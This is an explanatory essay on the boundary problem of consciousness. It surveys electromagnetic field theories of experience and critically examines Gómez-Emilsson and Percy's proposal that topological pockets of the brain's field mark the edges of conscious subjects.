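# Electromagnetic Field Topology as a Physical Boundary for Conscious Subjects

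## The boundary problem and the physics of fields

In the philosophy and science of consciousness, the boundary problem is the question of why an experience includes what it does and stops where it does. The better-known binding problem is the question of how the shape of a chair, the smell of a garden and a twinge of back pain join in one experience. Researchers who explain what joins them also need to explain why the joining stops.

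Some theories hold that experience belongs to the brain's electromagnetic field and not to its neurons. A field is continuous, which gives these theorists a ready answer to the binding problem, but it has no obvious edge, so the boundary problem is severe for them. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy (2023) proposed that the field's topology, meaning the features of its shape that survive stretching and bending, closes off pockets of field, and that each pocket is a subject. A subject is whatever has an experience. Their own term is "first-person perspective", and they don't attach any richer idea of a self to it, so someone who reports an experience of having no self still has a first-person perspective.

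### Why the middle of the scale

Neurons influence one another, as do brain regions, people in conversation, and the residents of a city. These are all connected systems, yet a person's experience seems to match only one of them, somewhere near the scale of a whole brain.

Erwin Schrödinger asked why unitary self-consciousness appears "precisely at the level of my body" rather than at the level of the cell, the organ or the state. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy date the passage to 1951, but Latten (2025), in *Schrödinger's Doctrine of Identity*, dates the book it comes from, *My View of the World*, to 1961 and the book's two parts to 1925 and 1960. Schrödinger answered that there is one mind and that the many minds are only an appearance. Havel documents in *Remarks on Schrödinger's Concept of Consciousness* that Schrödinger held this view from 1925 until shortly before his death.

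The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg gave the problem its name and its first detailed treatment in 1998. In *Causality and the Combination Problem*, Rosenberg (2012) argued that if tiny experiences never combine, the world should contain only flickers of experience at its smallest scales, and if they combine freely, it should contain one universal "ocean of experience" and no smaller subjects. Animals fit neither description. Rosenberg concluded that boundaries are harder to explain than combination, since things in nature can merge in many ways.

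Few people took up the boundary problem. In March 2023, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy searched Scopus, a database of scholarly papers, and found 92 papers on consciousness and the binding problem but only five on the boundary problem. They judged three of those five relevant.

### Five questions

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy split the problem into five, because a theory can answer one part and leave another untouched.

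Gómez-Emilsson and Percy begin with the sharp boundary of a conscious subject. If two people sit in a room and one has a toothache, the other does not feel it at all. It is unclear what in nature could make such a boundary, since most of the processes that might underlie consciousness vary by degree. Causal influence, for example, runs from a typist's brain through the fingers to the keyboard and back through the eyes, without a break at the skin. On their account, drowsiness and anaesthesia are compatible with a sharp boundary, because what fades is the content inside it.

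One reply is that the edge is fuzzy when a person attends to it closely. Another is that its hardness is an illusion. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer that an illusion of unity is itself an experience in which many pieces of information come together, so the same question applies to the illusion. Osborn (2026), of the University of Tasmania, went further in a philosophy conference talk and denied that experience has boundaries at all, with similar views about time and personal identity as precedents. Introspection is weak evidence here, since nobody can inspect the far side of their own edge. The toothache is better evidence, because anyone who denies edges has to explain what makes the pain one person's and not the other's.

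The boundary problem also arises at levels below the whole person. When someone looks at a chair in a garden, smells the roses and feels a sore back, partly different groups of neurons handle the sight, the smell and the pain. The group that handles smell might have a small experience of its own, of roses and nothing else. If it does, there must be a reason why the person's experience is always the large one that combines all three. If it doesn't, something must remove the smaller boundaries but keep the large one.

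The same puzzle arises at levels above the human. The members of a choir breathe and sing in time and adjust to one another by ear. If synchrony joins neurons into one subject, a choir seems to be a candidate too, and so perhaps are football teams, cities and markets. This needs a separate answer. A view on which physical interaction binds small experiences together explains how experience reaches the human scale, but not why it stops there. A panpsychist who allows no binding doesn't have to explain why it stops, but has trouble explaining why there is any experience at the human scale.

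Privacy concerns subjects of the same size. Two friends can lean their heads together without tasting each other's coffee. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy leave open whether this barrier is absolute. They mention studies of conjoined twins that suggest some sharing, and they note that enthusiasts for brain implants would treat privacy as a technical obstacle. They ask only that a theorist choose an answer and keep it consistent with the rest of the theory.

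The last question is continuity over time. A listener hears a held note as one thing from start to finish, although the brain's activity changes throughout, so the boundary has to shift with that activity, mostly without jumps. It also has to be able to vanish and return, because sleep, general anaesthesia and blows to the head interrupt experience, which later resumes.

### Functionalism and panpsychism

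These questions are also a problem for theories that don't involve fields. Functionalism is the view that the right organisation of causes or computations suffices for consciousness, whatever the material, but organisation exists at many scales at once. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, considered theories that assign each system a degree of consciousness according to its computations. Unless a theorist adds constraints, if a brain is conscious by such a measure, so are many of its parts, the brain plus some irrelevant appendage, and groups of people. Either there is "a bizarre proliferation of minds" or the measure tracks the wrong thing.

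An obvious fix is to look for densely connected regions and treat their sparser surroundings as boundaries. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that someone must then decide how much sparser the surroundings have to be. Also, any region rich enough to hold a human experience will have denser and sparser areas within it, and the theorist needs a reason to ignore those.

Artificial systems illustrate the difficulty. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) asks functionalists whether an AI's mind is in the processor, in the data centre, or spread across a network that includes the power plant. The paper contrasts such systems with living organisms, which maintain their own boundaries through metabolism. But the body's surface matches the boundary of experience poorly, because digestion and most of the brain's processing happen inside the skin without normally entering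 experience.

Panpsychism is the view that some form of experience is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world. Its best-known difficulty is the combination problem, the problem of explaining how the experiences of things like quarks and photons could add up to a human one. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, also lists the boundary problem of how these tiny experiences yield a consciousness with limits. A panpsychist who finds a rule for combining experiences must still explain why it doesn't also combine those of the singers in a choir.

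### Electric and magnetic fields

A field has a value at every point of space and time. For the electric field, that value is an arrow giving the direction and strength of the push on a small positive charge at that point, measured in volts per metre. The magnetic field is also an arrow at each point, measured in teslas, and it deflects moving charges. Charges produce electric fields, and currents, which are moving charges, produce magnetic fields. A change in either field also produces the other, which is why physicists treat the two as a single electromagnetic field.

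A field line is a curve that follows the field's direction at every point. Electric field lines usually start on positive charges and end on negative ones, although a changing magnetic field can make them form closed loops. Magnetic field lines have no such ends, because nobody has found a magnetic charge. Lines are a way of drawing the field, and the field is just as present between the drawn lines as on them.

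Fields from different sources add. At each point one lays the arrows end to end, and the total is

$$\mathbf{E} = \mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_2 + \mathbf{E}_3 + \dots$$

When two sources are present, the arrows of their fields add at each point, which is called superposition. Arrows that point the same way reinforce each other, opposed arrows cancel, and neither source blocks the other's contribution. Field lines do not add like this. To find the lines of two sources together, one must add the arrows and then trace new lines, which can look quite unlike either original set.

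### One neuron, then many

When a neuron fires, charged atoms rush in through its membrane at one place and an equal current flows out elsewhere, so a small loop of current runs through the surrounding tissue for about a millisecond. The electric field is strongest inside the membrane, where about 70 millivolts drop across a few nanometres, giving roughly ten million volts per metre. The field outside the cell is far weaker. An electrode 50 micrometres from the cell body might pick up 0.1 millivolts, which corresponds to a field on the order of one volt per metre.

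Farther out, the inflow and the outflow nearly cancel, because from a distance they seem to sit at almost the same spot. Physicists call such a pair a dipole. If a current $I$ enters and leaves the cell at points a distance $d$ apart, in tissue of conductivity $\sigma$, the field at a much larger distance $r$ along the line through the two points is approximately

$$E = \frac{I\,d}{2\pi\sigma r^3}$$

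The $r^3$ in the formula is the "cube of distance" that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy refer to when they say how fields weaken. (The field of a lone charge falls with the square.) For a current of a billionth of an ampere, a separation of a tenth of a millimetre and a typical tissue conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, the field one millimetre away is about fifty millionths of a volt per metre. At one centimetre it is a thousand times weaker. Skull and air change these figures at greater distances, but the formula gives a field above zero at every distance.

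The large pyramidal cells of the cortex stand side by side, roughly at right angles to its surface, so their currents tend to run in parallel. If ten thousand cells contribute equally and in step, their total is ten thousand times a single contribution. With random timing the contributions mostly cancel, and the total is typically only about a hundred times a single one, the square root of the number of cells. Synchrony therefore turns tiny contributions into a field that instruments can detect. Within active cortex this shared field commonly reaches a few volts per metre, about as strong as the field right beside a single cell's body, but it extends over millimetres or more. During seizures it can be many times stronger.

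Neuroscientists record the brain's electromagnetic field from inside and outside the head. *Fields or firings?*, a comparison of neural spikes and fields, notes that the same neural activity produces both the local field potentials that electrodes pick up inside the brain and the wider fields that EEG (electrical) and MEG (magnetic) record outside the head. EEG signals at the scalp are tens of millionths of a volt. The magnetic field just outside the head is around a tenth of a trillionth of a tesla, hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's.

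*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) summarises the field view of consciousness by saying that neurons' individual fields form a more global one when synchronised. This wording is slightly misleading, because there is only one electromagnetic field, whether or not the neurons are synchronised. A "neuron's field" is one cell's contribution to it. These contributions add together by superposition, and synchrony makes their sum larger and more orderly.

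### Where to draw the line

Defining the edge of a brain's field as the point where it drops below a fixed strength makes the boundary arbitrary. From far enough away, a patch of cortex behaves like a dipole, whose field weakens with the cube of distance, so a threshold a thousand times lower puts the boundary ten times farther out. There is no physical reason to prefer either threshold. The level at which background noise drowns out the signal is also unsuitable, because it depends on the instrument and on other activity nearby.

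The total electric field vanishes at a point only if all three of its components are zero there. In an irregular field this normally happens only at scattered points surrounded by nonzero field, so cancellation does not by itself enclose a region.

Rosenberg used two electric fields merging into a stronger one as an example of combination without mystery, since their vectors add and the original fields disappear into the sum. He derived the universal ocean from rules of this kind. *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, a speculative blog post by Gómez-Emilsson, treats the field's continuity as an advantage. The electromagnetic field is "the same field everywhere", so no observer has to choose which parts belong to it, as one must with a network of neurons. But the same field also extends without a break from one neuron through the cortex and skull to the head of the person in the next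 chair. Its strength only tapers along the way, so it gives no point at which to draw a boundary.

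## Where field theories of consciousness put the edge

Most field theorists arrived at their view through the binding problem. They argue, roughly, that an experience holds many things at once, while neurons are separate cells that each handle only a small part of what a person sees or hears. A field is one thing spread through space, and all those neurons contribute to it at the same time. These theorists therefore consider the field a better candidate than the neurons for whatever has the experience.

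Johnjoe McFadden, a biologist at the University of Surrey, has developed this argument most fully. In his conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory, experience is complex, causally active information in the brain's electromagnetic field.

### The argument from unity

The central distinction, which McFadden (2020) draws at length in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, is between integrating information in time and integrating it in space. Engineers say that an AND gate, a circuit element that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, integrates two bits. But its output is a single bit, which can't hold both inputs, and the inputs may have changed by the time the output appears. McFadden's larger example is a computer that searches photographs for the actress Jennifer Aniston. When the last gate produces the answer, the first gates may already be processing the next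 picture, so no physical thing contains the whole judgement at any single moment.

McFadden thinks neurons are in the same position. A cell that fires at the sight of Jennifer Aniston's face transmits only its firing rate. The other cells involved don't need to be any more connected to it than Oxford's colleges are to one another, as long as their signals eventually reach the muscles that say her name.

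In McFadden's field version of the gate, two oscillating dipoles act as transmitters, each either on or off, and a receiver responds only when both are on. The inputs and output are present at the same time, and the receiver can be anywhere the fields overlap.

Few people dispute that experience is unified, but a unified experience of a red ball doesn't need a single physical thing behind it, just as the word "red" doesn't need to be red. From the physicist Rolf Landauer's claim that information is physical, McFadden infers that integrated information needs a physically integrated carrier. A functionalist can reply that a causal chain is physical too, and that Landauer's claim is compatible with a carrier spread over many cells and several milliseconds.

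Jonathan Edwards, replying to McFadden, agreed that binding is a real problem but denied that a single neuron has access to only a few bits. A neuron can have up to 50,000 independent inputs, and what it receives is far richer than the firing rate it sends out. Edwards also doubted that the brain has a single unified field that could explain the richness of experience, and suggested that fields might matter where one cell combines its incoming signals. If so, the natural edge would be the cell's membrane, which is at least a real surface, but every head would then contain a vast number of candidate subjects.

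Some field theorists have themselves weakened the contrast between neurons and the field. In *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* (2024), Hunt, Jones and colleagues, including McFadden, point out that brain matter is electromagnetic from the atom up, and conclude that most physicalist theories are field theories whether or not their proponents admit it. This makes field theories look less exotic, but it also means that neurons are not a separate kind of thing to compare the field with.

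*An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (Barrett, 2014) raises a related objection. Earlier field theorists claimed that if a surgeon cut the outgoing nerve connections of a slab of cortex, the person could still report the experience the slab generates, because its field would still reach the rest of the brain. Barrett replied that cutting the connections changes the neural activity and therefore the field, since the brain has no field apart from the one its activity generates.

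The weakest step is probably the inference that the field brings information together because it is continuous. McFadden writes that each point of the brain's field integrates trillions of bits, and compares it to a television broadcast that phones can pick up in a thousand places. But at one point and one instant, the field is just six numbers, three for the electric part and three for the magnetic. Many different sets of contributions could add up to the same six numbers, just as 7 could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. McFadden found this same fault in the AND gate. A phone recovers the programme because it follows the signal over time and filters out other frequencies. The field across the whole brain does hold a great deal of information, but that information is spread over many places, as it is in the firing of many neurons.

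McFadden also argues that because photons travel at the speed of light, no space or time separates emission from absorption for a photon. The field would then have no extent to divide in its own frame. But special relativity gives light no frame of its own, and if it did, the argument would apply equally to starlight.

Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, are sympathetic to field theories and credit them with real progress on unity, but they question whether a field can keep each colour with its place. Seeing a yellow spot to the left of a red one requires experiencing yellow on the left and red on the right, not just both colours together. Synapses could in principle link each colour to its place, but a field has no such selective connections and seems only to pool everything.

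The pooling also has no natural stopping point because, as McFadden himself writes, the universe has a single electromagnetic field. Continuity alone would therefore produce Rosenberg's universal ocean, so every field theorist has to add a limit, such as one based on strength, synchrony, complexity or anatomy.

### How CEMI theory works

In CEMI theory, neurons and the brain's electromagnetic field influence each other. Neurons that fire in sync together contribute strongly to the field. The contributions of neurons that fire out of sync mostly cancel, so their information stays in the neurons, where McFadden thinks it is unconscious.

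Anything that enters the field then interferes with what was already there. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (McFadden, 2025) treats this interference as an analogue computation whose result is a new field pattern. Neurons respond to the pattern through voltage-gated ion channels, which are membrane proteins that open when the voltage across the membrane changes, and a neuron already close to firing may fire as a result. The brain therefore produces the field and is also affected by it. On this account, experience is what the information in the field feels like from the inside.

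Synchrony matters in the theory because a computation in space needs all its inputs at the same time. McFadden therefore predicts that awareness correlates more with the timing of neural firing than with its rate. He cites an experiment from David Leopold's laboratory in Tübingen on monkeys that had learned to pull a lever when a red dot vanished. In the early visual areas V1 and V2, rhythmic changes in the local field at 9 to 30 cycles per second tracked what the monkeys perceived, but the firing of cells didn't.

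This is decent evidence that synchrony matters to perception, but it doesn't show that it matters because of the field. Nerve signals passing back and forth between brain areas could produce the same correlation. McFadden answers that neurons carry the same information whether or not they fire together, so only a field theorist has a reason to expect synchrony. Others do offer reasons, such as that a cell may detect signals that arrive together. Jones and Hunt also cite studies in which synchrony failed to track the binding of colour and shape, and they note that neurons synchronise during anaesthesia and seizures too. McFadden accepts that they synchronise during seizures, but argues that a seizure's field, though strong, doesn't qualify as conscious because it carries almost no information about the outside world.

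McFadden also uses the field to explain why people can whistle while cycling but can't do long division while chatting. He proposes that unconscious tasks run along separate nerve paths, whereas conscious ones share a single field, where two thoughts interfere like ripples from two stones thrown into a pond. But ripples pass through each other unchanged, and so do electromagnetic fields, because of superposition. Any competition between two thoughts therefore has to happen where neurons respond to the total field. McFadden does describe such a process, in which a strong disturbance recruits more cells into its rhythm until it dominates, but in that case the neurons determine which thought prevails.

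### McFadden's edge

McFadden (2006), in *The CEMI Field Theory*, listed seven features of consciousness that a theory should explain, including binding, the one-at-a-time character of thought, and the link between consciousness and synchrony. The list doesn't include why a subject stops where it does, but Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025) set out his answer, with his help, in *The "Actor Framework" for artificial consciousness*. He places the subject's edge around all the neural networks whose fields are strong and synchronised enough to contribute to the brain's global field above the local background noise.

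Distance helps set the edge. McFadden estimates that the electrical disturbance from one firing neuron extends over only about 80 micrometres, a volume containing at most about 200 neurons. A signal in the field can travel farther only if relays of synchronised cells boost it along the way.

McFadden uses these relays to answer a common objection about split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. These patients seem to have two separate consciousnesses, although both halves still sit in one field. He replies that the operation cuts the relays, so information in each half's field stays in that half.

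That may be correct, but it is an awkward reply for a theory based on the unity of the field. The inner faces of the two halves lie against each other along the midline, so cells on either side of the gap are closer to one another than to most cells in their own half, and the field is continuous across the gap. If cutting nerve fibres is enough to divide a subject, those fibres were at least part of what unified it.

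On his website, *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory*, McFadden rules out telepathy because the brain's field is so weak outside the head that another brain could hardly detect it, let alone decode it. He adds that the head is a fairly good Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that screens out static electric fields. The conductor is mostly the salty fluid in and around the brain, whose charges shift until they cancel most of an outside field.

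This is a reasonable practical account of privacy, but the edge it describes is leaky. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through the head, and enough of the brain's own field gets out for EEG electrodes to record it.

McFadden's other condition is complexity, which excludes a toaster because its electromagnetic field can't encode complex computations or communicate thoughts. He holds that any field complex enough to represent things in the world has awareness, but only one that can influence action is conscious in the sense that interests him. Percy and colleagues put the strength needed to influence action at 2 to 4 volts per metre, and note that McFadden hasn't chosen a measure of the complexity needed for awareness. Candidates include the richness of the field's frequencies, the variety of its pattern in space and its irregularity over time, and these could give different results. None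 of them would settle where the boundary lies, either, since the cortex, half the cortex, and the cortex plus a bit of scalp could all pass.

The noise criterion has its own problems, which Percy and colleagues raise against field theories in general. They include Gómez-Emilsson and favour topological edges, so they have a stake in the result, but their objections don't depend on that. Suppose a patch of cortex produces a field of 3 volts per metre against background noise of 2. If the noise rises to 4, the patch drops out of the person's experience, although nothing in the patch has changed. Noise also fluctuates, so parts of a supposedly unified subject would flicker in and out.

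A fixed threshold avoids both problems but is arbitrary unless something physical changes at that field strength. McFadden can say that something does, since his threshold is the strength at which fields start to affect firing. But a very weak field might trigger one cell that was already close to firing and leave billions of others unaffected. The threshold therefore varies from cell to cell, and CEMI's edge is a matter of degree.

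Keppler (2021), in *Building Blocks for the Development of a Self-Consistent Electromagnetic Field Theory*, raises the same kind of objection under the name "demarcation problem". Keppler asks why any constraint a theorist puts on an ordinary field, whether on its shape, function or power to communicate, should mark the line between conscious and unconscious. This is not quite the same as the boundary problem, because someone could correctly sort every field into conscious and unconscious and still not know whether two adjoining conscious regions are one subject or two.

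### The rival edges

Mostyn Jones, who co-wrote the review with Hunt, relies on field strength, as McFadden does, but considers only local fields. He is a panpsychist who thinks everything consists of consciousness, so he only has to explain how scattered bits of it pool. In his view, they pool in the strong, continuous fields around the ion currents that run along nerve circuits. Because these fields weaken steeply with distance, minds in different heads stay separate, and activity inside a head stays subliminal where the field is too weak. Jones includes the retinas, so his conscious subject extends to the back of the eye. But if the field weakens steadily, so does the unity it provides, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a toothache to belong only partly to someone.

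Susan Pockett, of the University of Auckland, identifies experiences with particular patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field. In a conscious field, a surface layer of negative charge lies above two layers of positive charge, which are separated by a neutral layer. The pattern appears when feedback between brain areas reaches the top layer of the cortex. Pockett sets its minimum power at 50 microvolts squared per hertz, for frequencies from 1 to 100 hertz.

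The order of the charges is nearly a yes-or-no criterion, although it still requires a threshold for how little charge counts as neutral. But the pattern runs through the depth of the cortex, so it can distinguish which patches are conscious but doesn't determine how far one subject extends across the cortical surface. It therefore answers Keppler's question better than it solves the boundary problem.

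Lawrence Ward and Ramón Guevara use anatomy to set the boundary, placing experience in the field of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with almost all of the cortex. They argue that people are aware of the results of sensory processing but not its steps, and that these results come together in the thalamus. Thalamic failure is also closely involved in anaesthesia and other losses of consciousness. They also require the field to be strong, synchronous and complex, and say that isolated local fields elsewhere tend to cancel.

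Holding that a conscious subject can exist only in the thalamus rules out larger and smaller rival subjects. But the thalamus's field extends beyond its surface. If the subject ends where the tissue does, the field doesn't determine the boundary. If it ends where the field falls below a certain strength, the theory again faces the problem of setting a threshold. Jones and Hunt also doubt the location, because a detached retina distorts what a person sees and, they say, distortions in the thalamus do not.

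Alexander and Andrew Fingelkurts divide EEG recordings into stable stretches of roughly 100 to 900 milliseconds, separated by abrupt transitions. In their theory, each stretch reflects a group of neurons whose local field carries a simple experience. When stretches at several sites begin and end together, their experiences join. A site belongs to the joint experience if its transitions coincide with those at the other sites more often than expected by chance (p < 0.05).

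This gives experience fairly sharp edges in time and a natural account of how it can change while continuing. Its edge in space depends on a conventional statistical cut-off. With a longer recording, a weak coincidence that failed the test can pass it, although the brain is doing nothing different. A researcher could also run the test on electrodes from two heads and would have no statistical reason to ignore a positive result.

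Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, propose what they call General Resonance Theory. All matter has some rudimentary experience, and parts combine when they resonate, that is, when they oscillate at a shared frequency and exchange energy and information easily. The edge of a subject is set by the slowest frequency that all its parts share. The speed of the signals matters too, because it limits how much can take part within one cycle. If signals travel at speed $v$ and the shared frequency is $f$, the reach is about

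$$L = \frac{v}{f}$$

A nerve impulse moving at 10 metres per second travels 25 centimetres, close to the size of a head, in one cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm. But Hunt (2026), in *The Goo That Binds Us*, puts the speed of field effects between neurons at 50 kilometres per second and counts this as a great advantage for binding. At that speed, the distance per cycle is 1,250 metres for the same rhythm and 25 kilometres for a slow rhythm of 2 hertz. The signal would be far too weak to make anything resonate at that range, so the field's weakness, which is a matter of degree, keeps the subject inside the head.

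Hunt now stresses a mechanism called cross-frequency coupling, in which a slow rhythm controls the timing or strength of a faster one. This could explain how small, fast regions join a larger, slower one. Hunt and Schooler hold that the small regions still have their own experiences under one dominant subject.

The theory's proponents also readily accept large subjects. Hunt and colleagues describe work within the same theory proposing that people whose brain fields synchronise as they interact may merge into a larger cognitive system. The choir from the boundary problem might then be a subject for a while. This position is consistent and covers more of the boundary problem than most of its rivals, largely because it accepts the extra subjects that others try to exclude.

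Keppler moves from the ordinary field to its quantum vacuum state. In quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charge, even empty space contains a fluctuating field, called the zero-point field. Keppler proposes that all possible shades of experience are latent in it, which is not far from Rosenberg's universal ocean. An actual experience arises when a group of molecules couples so strongly to certain vibrations of the zero-point field that molecules and vibrations fall into one coherent state. This happens only when the strength of the coupling, $g$, passes a critical value:

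$$g^2 > g_c^2$$

This is a phase transition, like water freezing. The coupling can grow smoothly, but the collective state appears at one value, so the threshold isn't arbitrary. If Keppler is right about the physics, this is the best-motivated boundary among the field theories discussed so far.

The regions that the critical value encloses are only about 30 micrometres across, however. A person's experience needs a great many of them, and in Keppler's theory they are linked by waves of activity along ordinary axons and synapses. The critical value doesn't determine where that network ends. Jones and Hunt also regard the role of the vacuum field as highly conjectural, and there is no direct evidence for it yet.

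The table compares the proposals. Its last column uses short labels for four of the boundary problem's questions: smaller subjects, larger subjects, privacy and continuity over time. The remaining question, whether the edge is sharp, has its own column.

| Theory | What sets the edge | Sharp or a matter of degree | Questions it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEMI theory | Synchronised fields above noise, with enough complexity | Degree | Privacy; smaller subjects in part |
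| Jones | Strong local fields along nerve circuits | Degree | Privacy |
| Pockett | Layered charge pattern in the cortex | Nearly sharp in depth, open sideways | None directly |
| Ward and Guevara | The thalamus and its field | Sharp for the tissue, degree for the field | Smaller and larger subjects, by exclusion |
| Fingelkurts brothers | Sites that change state together | Abrupt in time, conventional in space | Continuity |
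| Hunt and Schooler | Slowest shared resonance | Constantly shifting | Smaller and larger subjects, by acceptance; continuity |
| Keppler | Coherent states of the vacuum field | Sharp for tiny regions, open for the brain | Continuity |

Percy and colleagues reviewed 21 field theories and scored them from 0 to 5 for how much detail they give on boundaries. The highest score was 3, which seven theories received for proposing a specific mechanism with some measurable quantities. The scores measure detail, so a theory with a high score may still be wrong.

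Barrett's own proposal avoids thresholds. It adapts integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is the information a whole system generates beyond what its parts generate. Barrett would apply this to patches of the field, so that the amount of experience in a patch is the integrated information intrinsic to it. A subject would be a patch where that amount reaches a local peak, meaning that slightly larger and slightly smaller patches both have less. A field that fades gradually could therefore still contain definite subjects.

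Nobody has a formula for integrated information in a continuous field. Existing measures need a system with separate parts, and in a continuous field an observer would have to choose them. Barrett insists that a proper measure must not depend on the observer's units, orientation or coordinates. Until someone finds one, we can't tell where integrated information peaks in a brain's field, or whether it has only one peak.

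## Topological pockets as the edges of subjects

Barrett's peaks of integrated information would give a subject a definite edge, but nobody can calculate them. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for the edge in the shape of the electromagnetic field, which physicists already know how to describe. The Qualia Computing blog post *Digital computers will remain unconscious until they recruit physical fields* (2022) had suggested that the boundary of a subject might come from "topological segmentation in physical fields". In their 2023 paper, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy make the definite claim that a subject is a topological pocket, a region of the field that the field's own topology closes off in space and time.

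Gómez-Emilsson and Percy equate subjects with pockets "axiomatically", so every closed pocket is a subject, however small or brief, and a person's experience at any moment is one such pocket. Their working example is several centimetres across and lasts a few milliseconds before the field changes and a new pocket, and so a new subject, replaces it. They leave the true size for experiments to settle. Other field theorists could use the same kind of boundary at their own scales, Keppler for his tiny coherent regions and McFadden for a whole brain.

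### A line that closes

A rubber band stays closed however far it stretches, and only cutting it opens it, with no half-closed stage in between. Field strength and synchrony vary continuously, so edges based on them need a threshold. One can tell whether a field line is closed by following it to see whether it returns to its starting point.

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which developed the proposal, gives a reason for wanting this kind of edge in its wiki article *Binding Problem*. Two sensations either belong to the same experience or they don't, whereas two brain areas can exchange any amount of information. QRI uses integrated information theory as an example. If someone adds connections one at a time between two conscious networks, at some point a single connection raises the integrated information of the whole above that of each half. The theory then implies that two subjects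 vanish and a larger one appears, although almost nothing physical has changed.

However, a single closed line doesn't enclose anything, any more than a ring of wire has an inside. To enclose a region, a field needs a closed surface that none of its lines cross. For a magnetic field $\mathbf{B}$, and an arrow $\mathbf{n}$ at right angles to the surface, the condition is

$$\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{n} = 0$$

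at every point of the surface. QRI describes a shape like this, in which the outermost looping lines form a closed surface.

A small magnet can produce one. Suppose it sits in a uniform background field and points exactly against it. The magnet's field dominates nearby and the background dominates far away. Between them lies a sphere that no line crosses, with radius

$$a = \left(\frac{\mu_0 m}{2\pi B_0}\right)^{1/3}$$

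where $m$ is the strength of the magnet, $B_0$ is the background field and $\mu_0$ is a constant of nature. For a strong magnet the size of a sugar cube in the Earth's field, the radius is about 16 centimetres. The magnet's lines return to it inside the sphere, and the Earth's lines go around the outside.

This edge needs no threshold, and it exists whether or not anyone draws it. But if the background field doubles, the radius shrinks to about 13 centimetres even though the magnet hasn't changed. Background noise caused the same problem for McFadden's theory. If the magnet tilts even slightly, some of its lines escape and the closed region disappears. A tiny physical change can therefore eliminate a pocket, and QRI criticised integrated information theory for the same kind of sensitivity. Gómez-Emilsson stresses that a change in topology can be a major physical event, as when magnetic lines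 reconnect on the Sun and launch trillions of kilograms of plasma. But the Sun's field stores enormous energy, whereas a slight tilt of a magnet changes the field only slightly everywhere.

QRI also argues that energy can't leave a closed pocket because field lines show the flow of energy. But field lines show the direction of the field, and electromagnetic energy flows at right angles to both the electric and magnetic fields. The magnet's influence extends beyond the sphere, so shaking the magnet will move a compass outside it.

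Gómez-Emilsson and Percy claim a more limited seal. They argue that while certain closed structures last, energy in the same range of frequencies can't cross the edge, so the fields inside and outside can't exchange information at those frequencies. Their precedents include knotted beams of light and total internal reflection, the effect that keeps light inside a glass fibre. *Electromagnetic Field Topology as a Solution to the Boundary Problem of Consciousness* (Gómez Emilsson and Percy, 2024), a set of conference slides, shows simulated field patterns in a resonant box, where conducting walls confine the field, and something in the brain would have to do the same.

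### The argument in steps

The 2023 argument can be set out as seven steps.

1. A subject has a sharp edge, at least sometimes, so its physical basis needs an edge that isn't a threshold on a scale.
2. That edge must be frame-invariant, meaning the same for all observers, however they move relative to one another.
3. The edge must have effects on the brain and not be epiphenomenal.
4. It must have those effects through the existing laws of physics.
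5. Topological features of a field can meet all of these requirements.
6. A field is unified by nature, so whatever lies inside one closed region of it belongs together.
7. A subject is therefore a pocket of the electromagnetic field, closed in space and time.

The requirement of frame invariance comes from relativity, since observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and so about what is in sync. The requirement that the boundary have effects comes from evolution, because natural selection could hardly have favoured a boundary that did nothing. In the 2024 slides, Gómez Emilsson and Percy allow that raw qualities of experience might be epiphenomenal in a sense, but hold that the boundary "simply cannot" be.

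Gómez-Emilsson and Percy use a traffic jam to show how a structure can have effects without new laws. A jam consists only of cars reacting to nearby cars, yet a driver caught in it can't go faster than the jam allows. A jam can also block a road, and the edge of a subject has to block something too.

The requirements narrow down the candidates but don't show that pockets are the only one left, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. A phase transition such as Keppler's would also be sharp, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think such mechanisms deserve further work. They also adopt earlier field theorists' claim that fields are unified, and acknowledge that their answer to the boundary problem depends on this answer to the binding problem. If fields aren't unified in this way, an edge around part of a field doesn't bring its contents together.

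### Experience before edges

The proposal assumes that the field already has experience, because topology can divide a field but can't give it experience. *The View From My Topological Pocket* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2023) makes this assumption explicit, proposing that if the fields of physics are "fields of qualia" (felt qualities), then boundaries in the field could be boundaries between subjects. The assumption is a form of panpsychism. Most panpsychists start with tiny experiences and look for a way to combine them, whereas QRI starts with one continuous field and looks for what divides it.

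Someone can accept that closed pockets exist but reject the assumption and deny that any of them is a subject. Accepting the assumption means expecting subjects in unlikely places. Gómez-Emilsson suggests, perhaps half in jest, that watching simulations of the Sun's field might help people empathise with the Sun, or with the pockets inside it.

On this assumption, the field outside every pocket is also a subject, an enormous one with holes in it, much like Rosenberg's ocean, unless some further condition excludes it. In *The Reality of Wholes*, a later blog post, Gómez-Emilsson defines a pocket as a region where a continuous path connects any two points without crossing a pinch point or separation. Everything outside the magnet's sphere fits this definition too. A rule that pockets must be finite would exclude this outer region only if the universe is infinite.

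### The revision of May 2026

In the same post, Gómez-Emilsson acknowledged strong criticisms of the proposal's viability and conceded that electromagnetic topology "might not be it", but did not give up on topology altogether. The May 2026 essay is an attempt to repair the argument.

The 2023 paper listed equipotential surfaces, which join points of equal voltage, among the patterns that topology describes. Gómez-Emilsson now rejects edges that depend on a chosen value, such as a particular voltage. Only differences in voltage have physical effects, so adding one volt everywhere has none, but it moves the surface where the voltage is zero.

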